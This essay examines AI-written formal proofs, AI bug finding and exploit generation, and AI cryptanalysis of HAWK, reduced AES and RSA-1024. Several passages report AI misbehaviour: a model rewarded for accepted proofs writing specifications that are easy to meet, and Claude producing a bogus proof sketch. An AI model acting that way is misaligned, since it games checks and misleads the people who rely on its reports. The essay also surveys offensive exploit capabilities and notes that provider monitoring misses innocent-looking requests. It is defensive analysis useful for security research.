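Lean accepts the theorem, but despite its reassuring name, it doesn't show whether the program refuses a withdrawal. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 (for example, 3 − 5 = 0), and the theorem is true for any two numbers. The real program might store balances as unsigned 64-bit numbers. If it lets a customer withdraw $5 from an account that holds $3, the new balance is 2⁶⁴ − 2, or about 18 quintillion dollars. A useful specification would use 64-bit numbers and require the program to refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance.

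The theorem is also about a simplified copy of the program that uses ideal numbers instead of the machine's. This can happen on a larger scale when an AI finds the original program too complicated, writes a simpler version and proves that correct. The bugs may well be in the complicated parts it left out. Running both versions on the same inputs, as the CPython project did, catches many differences but not all.

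A third danger is an assumption that few readers notice. The statement "If the program finishes, its answer is correct" is true of a program that never finishes. Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one line of a specification requires a message to be shorter than 100 bytes, and a definition hundreds of lines away requires it to be at least 128 bytes, no message satisfies both. Every claim about such messages is then true, including the claim that the program is secure.

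All of this is more likely when an AI writes both the specification and the proof. If its training rewards accepted proofs, it also rewards specifications that are easy to meet. This can happen without intent to deceive. Checking the proofs with more kernels would not help, because the proofs are valid.

A free prover could help to find such faults. The user can give it only the assumptions and ask for a proof of False, which exists if the assumptions contradict each other. Asking for an example that satisfies all of them is better, since failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that there is none. The user can also break the program deliberately, for instance by removing the check on withdrawals, and ask the prover to prove the theorem again. If the prover succeeds, the specification is too weak to detect that fault. A maintainer could run these tests on private code without sending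 it to anyone.

### How much checking remains

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such results but doesn't claim to know they are true without studying them. The objection is fair when readers take a company's word that its code passed. It is weaker when they rerun the check themselves, though they still rely on Lean and learn little about why the theorem is true.

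Formal proofs can be useful even if people still have to check some of the code. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they have to read one line and Mathlib's definitions of a few basic concepts, and can ignore the other 13 million lines. For the classification of finite simple groups, they have to read 5,600 lines of essential definitions, about 2% of the code that the statement's file imports. That is a lot of work for a specialist, but far less than checking the journal proof, which runs to thousands of pages.

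The reader doesn't always have to be an expert in Lean. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that AI had formalised Taylor's own papers correctly. More than a dozen colleagues have now verified papers this way. The method requires a subscription to a frontier model. The person reading the formal statement also already knows exactly what the theorem should say, an advantage that many software users lack.

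One specification can sometimes cover many tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an example, the translation of a textbook from Rocq to Lean. A correct translation has to preserve meaning, so the team defined correctness once for all the translations and had a computer check each one. The crash-freedom proofs save work in the same way, but they miss errors that don't cause a crash. When software needs its own specification, as a payment system does, someone still has to read that specification.

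### The cheap "verified" label

Someone who wants to mislead customers can take advantage of all this, because AI can now produce many theorems with little expert work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that choose what to verify in a codebase, write the specifications and prove them. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs show that such theorems can be useful, but the number of theorems is a poor measure of security, because a supplier could advertise 1,200 true theorems about a program and leave out the one its security depends on.

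Free provers seem to add little to the risk that suppliers will lie about verification. Anyone can write a one-line theorem named "secure" that proves nothing, without using AI, though it would fool only buyers who never open the file. A prover lets a dishonest supplier hide that theorem among thousands of genuine proofs, so a reviewer would take much longer to find it. But closed models can do this too, and their providers' monitoring would probably not stop it, because a request to verify code looks innocent.

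No published case appears to show a supplier selling insecure software with a deliberately misleading formal proof. The documented cases are milder or come from mathematics. Experts quickly exposed Kumar's Collatz disproof as a stunt, and the broad claims for lean-zip overstated what its theorem, though real, proves.

The clearest false claim concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In late 2025 David Budden, formerly associated with DeepMind, announced a solution in Lean and bet $10,000 on it. Lean users discussed the claim in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026). Jason Rute, who had followed the files Budden shared, reported that the early ones assumed much of what they were supposed to prove and didn't compile, and that the only one Lean accepted was far from complete. He concluded that Budden had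 promised a proof but never had a working one.

The discussion also exposed errors in a public formal statement of the problem, which Budden had said he was using. A solution counted as lasting forever only if its lifetime T was infinite, but the statement defined T as a real number, which cannot be infinite. It also let anyone choose the region of space where the equations had to hold. Mirek Olšák chose an empty region, where they hold automatically because there are no points to check. In about 20 lines of Lean, Olšák proved both that lasting smooth solutions never exist and that solutions never break down, and jokingly presented this as a full solution. OpenAI settled the version of the problem that includes an outside force in September 2026 and published a Lean proof with the announcement, as Hales notes.

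Budden's claim was discredited within a few hours, according to Buzzard. Rute expects Lean users to scrutinise any proof of such a famous problem quickly, and is more worried about minor theorems that nobody examines. Most theorems about software are like this, since few people outside a project have reason to read the specification of a file parser. Mathematicians have begun to organise the checking. Kim Morrison, who ran the lean-zip experiment, has launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, according to Lean's news page. A company buying "verified" software can similarly ask for the formal statements in a separate file, the list of axioms, the exact version of the program the statements cover, and the name of an independent person who has read them.

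## Provers as bug finders for defenders and attackers

A prover can also find bugs by searching for a proof that a program violates its specification. Mistral AI tested Leanstral 1.5 this way on 57 code repositories. Anyone can run the same kind of search, whether to fix the bugs or exploit them.

### Leanstral's search through 57 repositories

Aeneas first translated the Rust code into Lean. Leanstral then inferred from the code what the programmers had probably intended, and wrote properties the code should have. It made four attempts to prove each property and, if all four failed, four attempts to prove its negation.

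The search flagged 47 properties as violated. Eleven of these flags, about 23%, pointed to real bugs, and five of those bugs had not been reported on GitHub before. A maintainer would have to read a little over four reports for each real bug and about nine for each new one.

A tool that relies on Lean can still have this high a rate of false alarms, because Lean guarantees only that the property is false of the translated code, and the property Leanstral generated may not be one the code needs to satisfy. For example, Leanstral might generate the property that a function for averaging two numbers works for every pair, when the rest of the program only calls it with numbers below 1,000. The proof that the function fails for huge numbers would be correct, but nobody would need to fix anything. Mistral AI does not say how many of the 36 false alarms came from such unnecessary properties and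 how many from other causes, such as translation errors. It also does not say how many properties Leanstral could neither prove nor refute, or how many bugs it missed.

The one bug that Mistral AI describes in detail is the overflow at the largest 64-bit number. It was in a function for zigzag decoding. Zigzag encoding stores signed numbers as unsigned ones by alternating between the two signs:

```
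signed      0   -1    1   -2    2
unsigned    0    1    2    3    4
```

To decode an odd number, a program can add 1, halve the result and change the sign, so that 3 becomes −2. The largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, is odd and should become −2⁶³. But adding 1 to it wraps round to 0, so this method returns 0. A property such as "decoding an encoded number returns the original" would then fail for just one of the 2⁶⁴ possible numbers. The property can't be proved, but its negation is easy to prove by giving that number and doing the calculation.

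Mistral AI argues that testing and fuzzing would typically miss such an overflow. Purely random inputs would miss it, but testers often try the largest and smallest values deliberately, and an SMT solver such as Z3 finds this kind of overflow quickly once someone has stated the property. Leanstral generated the property without help, so the example is better evidence of its ability to guess specifications than to prove theorems.

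### One proof for every input, or one bad input

If P(x) means that the program behaves properly on input x, the two sides want to establish opposite statements:

```
defender:  for every input x, P(x)
attacker:  for some input x, not P(x)
```

Either a property or its negation is true, but not both, so work on proving one can help with the other. When a proof fails, the step where the prover got stuck often shows which case is suspicious, as it did for several libraries in the crash-freedom project. A maintainer can use that information to write a patch, but an attacker who runs the same prover on the same public code gets the same information. It may be useless to both, because provers also fail on true properties that are too hard for them. Leanstral also tries to prove the negation, which settles some of these cases.

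Defenders have much more work to do than attackers. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and its maintainers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. Their chance of fixing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. A proof that a property holds for every input avoids this problem for that property.

However, a counterexample helps an attacker only if they can send the bad input to a running system and the resulting failure is useful to them. A decoder that returns 0 for one rare number may never give an attacker anything useful.

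### Adding a solver to a model that reads code

A language model can find bugs by reading code, so formal analysis is worth adding only if it finds bugs the model would otherwise miss. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 popular web applications with about 1.16 million lines of Python.

Symbolic execution runs a function on symbols instead of actual values. At each branch it records the condition for taking it, such as "the price is above 100", then uses a solver to look for values that meet all the conditions and make the function fail. The team used CrossHair, an open-source tool that does this for Python using the Z3 solver. CrossHair needs a specification for each function and a model of any database the function uses. Real applications come with neither, so Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both. CrossHair could then run 81% of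 the 5,406 functions that had specifications, compared with 4.5% without the database model and other supporting code.

Most of the failures CrossHair found were not bugs. They were in 1,609 functions, and a separate AI reviewer judged that 226 of these (14%) contained a real bug. That rate is even lower than Leanstral's 23%, for a similar reason. A model had guessed the specifications and simplified the database. But the team added a step that Mistral AI does not mention. For each bug the reviewer accepted, the model had to write a test that made the unmodified application fail.

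For comparison, the same model inspected the same files without CrossHair or specifications:

| | With specifications and CrossHair | Inspection only |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reproduced by a test | 1,050 | 1,824 |
| Bugs the other method missed | 312 | 1,086 |
| Estimated cost | At least $2,821 | $1,637 |
| Judged real in a blind sample of 50 | 72% | 70% |

Inspection found more bugs for less money, although its cost excludes testing the 738 functions in which both methods found a bug. Inspection mostly found wrong outputs, while the formal method mostly found crashes on odd inputs that the application should have rejected. For example, one application checked that text contained only digits before converting it to a number. Python's digit check accepts a superscript 2, but converting it to a number causes an error, so the request failed.

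CrossHair found 221 of the 1,050 bugs. Claude noticed the other 829 while writing the specifications, before CrossHair had run. Most of the benefit therefore came from having to state what each function should do. CrossHair's contribution was smaller but harder to replace, because it found 45 bugs that Claude had missed both while inspecting the code and while writing specifications.

### Bugs that ordinary AI review missed

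Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, reports the same effect with a full proof assistant. Monad accepts transactions before it has finished running earlier ones, so it has to use a slightly old balance to check whether someone can pay a fee. To make this safe, it reserves part of each balance for fees. The company wanted to prove in Rocq that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. If one can't, the whole chain could stop.

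The first design checked only the balance of a transaction's sender. But the transaction could, through a contract, spend money from another person's account, including the reserve. Category Labs found this mistake in 2025, within a few weeks of starting to write the proof by hand and before anyone had written the code. In June 2026 the company gave the old design document to Claude Opus 4.8 for an ordinary review. Claude missed the mistake but found a different, arguably subtler one.

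A later design let users change the size of their reserve and had a timing error. The company tried several models on it:

| Model | Date | Ordinary review | With Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | Not tried | Found, when asked for a counterexample after proving its own design |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Missed | Found, while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | Missed | Found, by reading an old proof of another design |
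| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Found | Not tried |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Found | Not tried |

Newer models could find this bug without Rocq, but Opus 4.8 still missed two others in the company's C++ code. One of them had crashed a computer on Monad's test network, and Claude failed to find it in repeated reviews. When the company supplied a formal specification and asked for a sketch of a proof, Claude wrote a bogus one. The company then asked for a counterexample to the specification, and Claude found the bug.

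The other error was a read that ran past the end of one array into the next. The two arrays sit side by side in memory, so the code looks harmless, but the C++ standard forbids such a read and compilers may produce wrong code for it. A proof about the C++ code exposed the error. Claude missed it even when the company asked it to look specifically for this kind of error.

Category Labs warns that its sample is too small for firm conclusions, and that newer models may have been trained on earlier discussions of some of the bugs. The sample also favours formal methods, because formal work had already uncovered most of the bugs in it.

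Category Labs now has its models look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. It found that models can spend days trying to prove a false statement, then refute it at once when asked. Leanstral's pipeline attempts the proof first, but this wastes little time because it stops after four attempts. All of Category Labs' trials used closed models.

### When a test is not enough

Maintainers also have the opposite problem: too many bug reports. Language models produce so many false reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, have announced the end of their reward programme. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) proposes that an AI should attach to its report a machine-checked proof that the bug is real.

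For most bugs this would be excessive, since a maintainer can run a test and watch the program fail. The exception is software that does several things at once. Suppose two threads each add an item to an empty list. Both read the list as empty, one writes its item, and the other then overwrites it. The bug appears only if the threads' steps happen in a certain order. In one program the researchers wrote, the bug often took more than a thousand runs to appear, so a maintainer who ran the test ten times might reject a correct report.

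A Mizzle proof shows in Rocq that one particular order of steps leads to the failure, so it doesn't matter how rarely that order occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote such proofs for all 57 small OCaml programs with known bugs in each of three runs. The cost averaged $0.43 for one kind of bug and $0.71 for another. Existing tools detected the first kind nearly as well. ThreadSanitizer, a free program that watches for conflicting memory accesses, caught 31 of 34 when each program was run 100 times.

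The experiment measured only the cost of proving the bugs, because the researchers told Claude that each program had one. In a separate trial, Claude searched an OCaml library called Saturn and found and proved two new bugs. One showed up about once in 20,000 runs, even with a script designed to trigger it.

### Finding and exploiting flaws without a theorem

An attacker can confirm a flaw with a working exploit and doesn't have to convince a maintainer that it is real. The strongest results on finding exploitable flaws come from systems that don't prove theorems.

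*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) uses "proof" to mean a demonstration run by a computer. In its system, a language model first studies known vulnerabilities and writes deliberately oversensitive detectors, which are programs that search source code for similar patterns. For each suspicious place the detectors find, a model sets up a copy of the target software and tries to attack it. A small trusted program then checks whether the attack gained a forbidden ability. To test for reading private files, for example, the program hides a random secret in a file and accepts the attack only if it returns the secret.

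The researchers tested the system on 66 known vulnerabilities, 20 of which criminals or spies had already exploited:

| System | Language model | Found, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (code search with fixed rules) | None | 6 |
| Semgrep (code search with fixed rules) | None | 17 |
| Codex, working alone | GPT-5.5 | 37 |
| Claude Code, working alone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 |
| Antiproof | GLM-5.1 | 59 |
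| Antiproof | GPT-5.5 | 64 |

The agents working alone had 30 minutes per target and might have found more with more time. The researchers had also studied over 400 earlier vulnerability reports from the projects they tested, which may have helped the detectors. GLM-5.1's result matters most here because it is a general-purpose, open-weight model that anyone can download, and it came within five of the best result without a theorem prover.

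Shakevsky and colleagues then scanned 50 widely used projects, with 136 million lines of code, for $2,828. The detectors flagged 17,574 places in the code, and 510 attacks passed the final check, which works out to about $5.50 per attack. The team had time to review only 100 findings by hand, and these have so far led to 12 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They attacked only their own copies of the software and are reporting confirmed flaws to the maintainers.

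Closed models improved at the same task very quickly in 2026. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. The model exploited its findings only twice in several hundred attempts, and the team, most of whom work at Anthropic, concluded that defenders had the advantage. That conclusion was out of date a month later, when Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

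Both models did this by reading code, running the program and looking at what happened. Neither used formal proofs. AddressSanitizer, the free memory checker also used in the lean-zip test, confirmed the memory errors. None of the 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Mozilla were false positives.

### What a prover adds for an attacker

A free prover's marginal risk depends on what it adds to fuzzers, Z3, CrossHair and open-weight general models such as GLM-5.1. Leanstral found five new bugs in 57 repositories, and Mistral AI does not claim that any of them would let an attacker break into a system. On this evidence, a specialised prover adds little to what attackers already have.

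A prover could still help attackers in a few situations. An attacker could use a proof to confirm that a rare timing bug exists before making thousands of failed attempts to trigger it. A prover could also help with errors that cause no crash, such as a program paying out too much money, which a memory checker doesn't detect. But an attacker can usually check for such an error by trying it on a private copy of the program.

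The remaining advantage of a free prover for an attacker is secrecy. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that AI companies' monitoring will matter less and less as people run powerful models on their own computers. But every open-weight model offers the same secrecy, and an attacker who wanted it would probably choose a general model that can also write the exploit.

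When one of these other tools searches for exploits and finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, but a completed proof rules out any violation of the property it covers, so the maintainer can stop looking for one. An attacker gains almost nothing from the same proof beyond knowing to look elsewhere.

### Slow patches and the short term

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) predicts that AI will help attackers more at first. Defensive tools that find flaws work equally well for attackers. Attackers lose little when an attack fails, while a faulty patch can break a working system. Patches also take a long time to reach users, an average of 471 days for hospitals.

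Anthropic's researchers have since measured how quickly a language model can turn a security patch into a working exploit. A published patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker can work backwards from it and target people who haven't installed it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had written eight after about 12 hours. For these patches, the median delay between the fix appearing in the public source code and reaching users was 19 days. The model also received 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret, and produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at about $2,000 each.

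These tests left out parts of a real attack, such as finding victims and avoiding detection. The Firefox exploits also ran against the engine alone, without the browser's other protections. Even so, the tests are direct evidence that the time between a patch and an attack has shrunk. Anthropic's backlog of reported but unpatched bugs is evidence that developers have not sped up their fixes to match.

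Attackers may also find bugs that defenders have missed, even if both use similar models. Category Labs mentions a method from ecology for estimating how many remain. If one search finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m are in both, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. With Granberry and colleagues' counts, this gives 1,824 × 1,050 / 738, or about 2,600 functions with bugs. The two searches together found 2,136, so over 450 would remain even after two rounds of AI bug-finding. The formula assumes that the searches were independent, but both used the same model, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

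### Proofs and the long term

Guo and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards defenders later, partly because AI will make formal verification affordable. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to win in the long run, and cite fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which now protect much open-source software. Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the supply of bugs would be a more durable answer than faster patching, and suggest memory-safe languages and hardware protections. Proofs would serve the same purpose, because a proof that a program never reads outside its memory rules out every flaw of that kind in the code it covers, not just the one a patch would fix.

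The argument is strongest for new software, whose developers can run a prover before release. Schneier on Security makes this distinction about AI bug-finding in general. Its greatest concern is old software and household devices that nobody maintains or that cannot accept updates. A proof doesn't help the owner of such a device unless someone can install the proved version. Proofs also depend on their specifications. zkSecurity, which sells security audits, predicts in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that reviewing specifications for gaps will become its own discipline.

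Measurements now support the case that attackers have a short-term advantage. The case for defenders is still mostly a forecast, and how soon it comes true depends less on the provers than on how quickly proved software replaces the software people have installed.

### The search for a recorded attack

None of these studies and incident reports describes anyone using an automated prover, free or closed, to attack software. Attacks on encryption are a separate question because the attacker's problem there is mathematical.

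The absence is only moderately reassuring. Guo and colleagues point out that most reports of real attacks describe the damage but not the steps that led to it, so attackers could have used a prover without anyone mentioning it. Their survey also predates the strong free provers of 2026.

Known attacks on zero-knowledge circuits, a field close to formal verification, suggest that attackers have had easier options. These circuits, which some blockchain systems rely on, let one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. zkSecurity reports that the first two known exploits against live circuits came in 2026. Neither system had properly completed a set-up step, and the company says an AI model given a very simple prompt detects this mistake immediately. By one security firm's count, monthly thefts from cryptocurrency projects rose from 16 in January to a record 50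 in August, though the amount stolen in August was about half of July's. zkSecurity attributes the rise to cheaper bug-finding with AI, which makes small projects worth attacking, but the counts don't show how many of the thieves used AI.

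## AI attacks on encryption: HAWK, reduced AES and old RSA keys

Encryption can fail even when programmers make no mistakes, because it relies on mathematical problems that are believed, but not proved, to be hard. An overflow exploit, by contrast, depends on a programmer's mistake. If mathematical skill in AI is dangerous by itself, the danger should therefore appear first in encryption.

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A block cipher scrambles data one fixed-size block at a time, using a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Either has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. An attack that takes 2¹²⁸ steps is far beyond any existing computer.

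### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signatures in use today. HAWK had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards institute, after two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys.

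HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Earlier research had shown that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry was within reach. Mythos Preview found one. Estimates of the work needed to recover a key fell as follows, with the two larger sizes measured by the cost model in HAWK's own specification:

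| Key size | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a small test size) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | at most 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | at most 2¹⁸² |

For the smallest size, the attack takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times fewer steps. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, says this turns an impractical attack into one that takes a few hours on a single server. Attacks on the larger sizes are still impractical. HAWK could regain its original security by doubling its keys, but it would lose much of the efficiency that made it appealing. According to Birch, its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process. Nobody had deployed it.

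The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea too early, a second worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until both accepted the attack. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

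The attack on HAWK combined techniques that specialists already knew, which suggests that nobody had examined the scheme thoroughly enough. Other schemes with few human reviewers may have similar weaknesses.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES is the most widely used block cipher. Its 128-bit version repeats a scrambling procedure for 10 rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved the best version of one type of attack on seven-round AES.

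This is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker computes a huge table about the middle rounds in advance, guesses parts of the key to work inwards from both ends, and looks for a match in the table. One stage of the earlier version had to try 256 values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings made up for this, and the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how running time is measured, which is a loss of roughly 8 to 10 bits of security.

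The attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ steps, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choice. Encrypting that many blocks would take more than a trillion years at a trillion blocks per second. The attack does not apply to the full cipher, which has three more rounds.

In early runs, the model concluded that nobody could improve on existing attacks on AES. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem and need "a good amount of prompting", it rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three substantive messages, none containing mathematics. One told the model to stop looking for "low hanging fruit". The attack reached its published form after about a week and a billion tokens of output, at a cost of about $100,000.

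The attack on HAWK matters more in practice than the one on reduced AES, and public-key schemes may remain more vulnerable to such attacks than block ciphers. Designers of block ciphers can make them as messy as they like, which leaves little structure for an attacker to use. Public-key methods, including signatures, need a mathematical operation that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the private key. Few such operations are known, and the mathematical structure behind them can contain shortcuts, as HAWK's lattice did.

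### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA

RSA, an older public-key method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number N into its two primes. Modern systems nearly always use an N of at least 2,048 bits, but some old ones still use 1,024. On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind published two ways to attack 1,024-bit keys with fewer resources. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes both.

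The first concerns forged signatures. In the simplest form of RSA, a signature s on a message m is a number whose e-th power leaves remainder m when divided by N. Take N = 55 and e = 3:

```
18^3 leaves remainder 2, so 18 is the signature on 2
42^3 leaves remainder 3, so 42 is the signature on 3
18 × 42 leaves remainder 41
41^3 leaves remainder 6, so 41 is the signature on 6
```

Someone who has the signatures on 2 and 3 can therefore multiply them to get the signature on 6 without knowing the key. Many standards prevent this by adding fixed data, called padding, to each message before signing it. The product of two padded messages is then very unlikely to be correctly padded.

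Experts did not know how much padding helps when an attacker can submit chosen messages to a signing device. DeepMind found that padding gives no protection against mathematical shortcuts if the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. Its agents wrote a program that forged a signature for a 1,024-bit test key from an earlier academic study. The program used a measured 3.5 times less computing time than that study, and less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key. Forgery is harder if the attacker controls only a 32-byte digest of the message. For that case, DeepMind estimates, from calculation rather than measurement, that its new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous best.

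The second attack is on many keys at once. Keys of the same length can share one large preliminary computation, and the agents found a method that breaks each additional 1,024-bit key with about one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier methods of this kind needed.

People guided the agents and contributed more here than in Anthropic's two cases. The DeepMind researchers Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta led the work, with the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé. The work involved no attacks on real systems, and RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these methods.

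AI can also make an old attack cheaper by doing the engineering. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes how a team at the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in September 2026. Its coding system, Devin, took about three weeks to build and run software for the number field sieve, a decades-old method. The computing would have cost roughly $400,000 at market prices. Factoring a single 1,024-bit key the same way would cost about $30 million, according to the paper. A forgery that takes less than a thousandth of that work would cost under $30,000, but it would only work against a device that signs whatever the attacker submits.

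### What formal proof contributed

No account of the HAWK, AES or RSA work mentions a proof assistant. The researchers checked their results in other ways:

| Result | Main check |
|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Ran the attack and recovered keys |
| Larger HAWK keys | Estimated the cost from the same method |
| AES-128, seven rounds | Two researchers studied the argument for nearly a month |
| RSA-1024 forgery, attacker controls half the block | Ran the attack on a test key |
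| RSA-1024 forgery, attacker controls a short digest | Theoretical estimate |

An attack that can be run is trivial to check by seeing whether it recovers the key. Mythos Preview also produced an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic is much more confident in this result than in the AES one, although it has spent less time studying the LEA attack.

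A proof in Lean could have saved some of the month spent on AES, but an expert would still have to check the formal statement, including how it defines and counts steps. Arguments about ciphers also often assume that intermediate values behave like random numbers. Nobody can prove this for a particular cipher, so a formal proof would have to assume it.

Formal proof did play a large part in a later result. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal research model, with Lean proofs. One describes an algorithm by which a quantum computer could attack the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new post-quantum standards. Nobody can test it by running it, because no suitable quantum computer exists. Martin (2026) points out in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models have compared the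 formal statements with the papers.

The theorem matters to theory but is of no use to attackers for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results two weeks early, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For lattices of a fixed rank, the running time grows roughly as n^(c × log n), where n is the size of each structured component and c is a constant. Both standards use n = 256, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 256¹²⁵, so the estimate implies an exponent above 125. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the exponent would be 8 and the attack would take 2⁶⁴ operations, which would be alarming. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations than the new one but are still hopelessly impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels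 by adding components while keeping n fixed, so the slow growth in n does not directly weaken them. The panel expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will ever make it practical.

In November, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces them partly to six AI-written papers from Google. According to Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, the papers prove, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long the number field sieve takes. Attackers could already run the sieve, and the proofs do not make it faster.

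Proof is most useful for attacks that nobody can run, which are harmless at present. Defenders still need to know about them when choosing standards meant to last for decades. Attackers benefit much more from general mathematical and programming ability than from skill at writing Lean.

### How close an open-weight model comes

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models can break cryptographic schemes. Its 191 tasks cover six families of schemes, including block ciphers, hash functions and signatures. Most of the schemes had lost in NIST competitions. The model receives a scheme's source code and has to write a program that breaks it, while a separate container holds the secret keys. In games where a random guess would win half the time, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing achieves about once in 800 tries.

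A practical attack was already public for 49 of the schemes. The other 142, with a few exceptions, had no known practical attack, so the team also tested weakened versions of them.

| Model | Weights | Broken, of 49 with known attacks | Broken in at least one version, of the other 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 36 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 37 | 29 |
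| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 42 | 61 |

GLM-5.2 came last, not far behind three of the closed models but much further behind Mythos 5, and it broke nothing that every other model had missed. Some of its successes on the first group may be recall of published attacks. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, is a better test of reasoning because the efficient attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos 5 found an attack on that core that needs about a quarter as much data as the simpler of the two published methods. GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5 failed at every difficulty setting.

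When the models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had working code. GLM-5.2 most often failed by handing the problem to a general-purpose solver, such as a SAT or SMT solver, that did not finish. A free specialised prover would not help much, because it writes Lean proofs, not attack programs. A dangerous free system is more likely to come from a better general model. The benchmark dates from July and does not include newer open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so GLM-5.2's score probably underestimates what freely downloadable models can do now.

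### Disclosure and withheld methods

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publication, and announced it on NIST's public mailing list when the paper came out. It also gave advance copies to the US government and companies. Disclosure was straightforward because nobody used HAWK and the AES attack was impractical. Anthropic asked at the time what researchers should do if a model broke something that people depend on.

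On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government but are not publishing the methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks.

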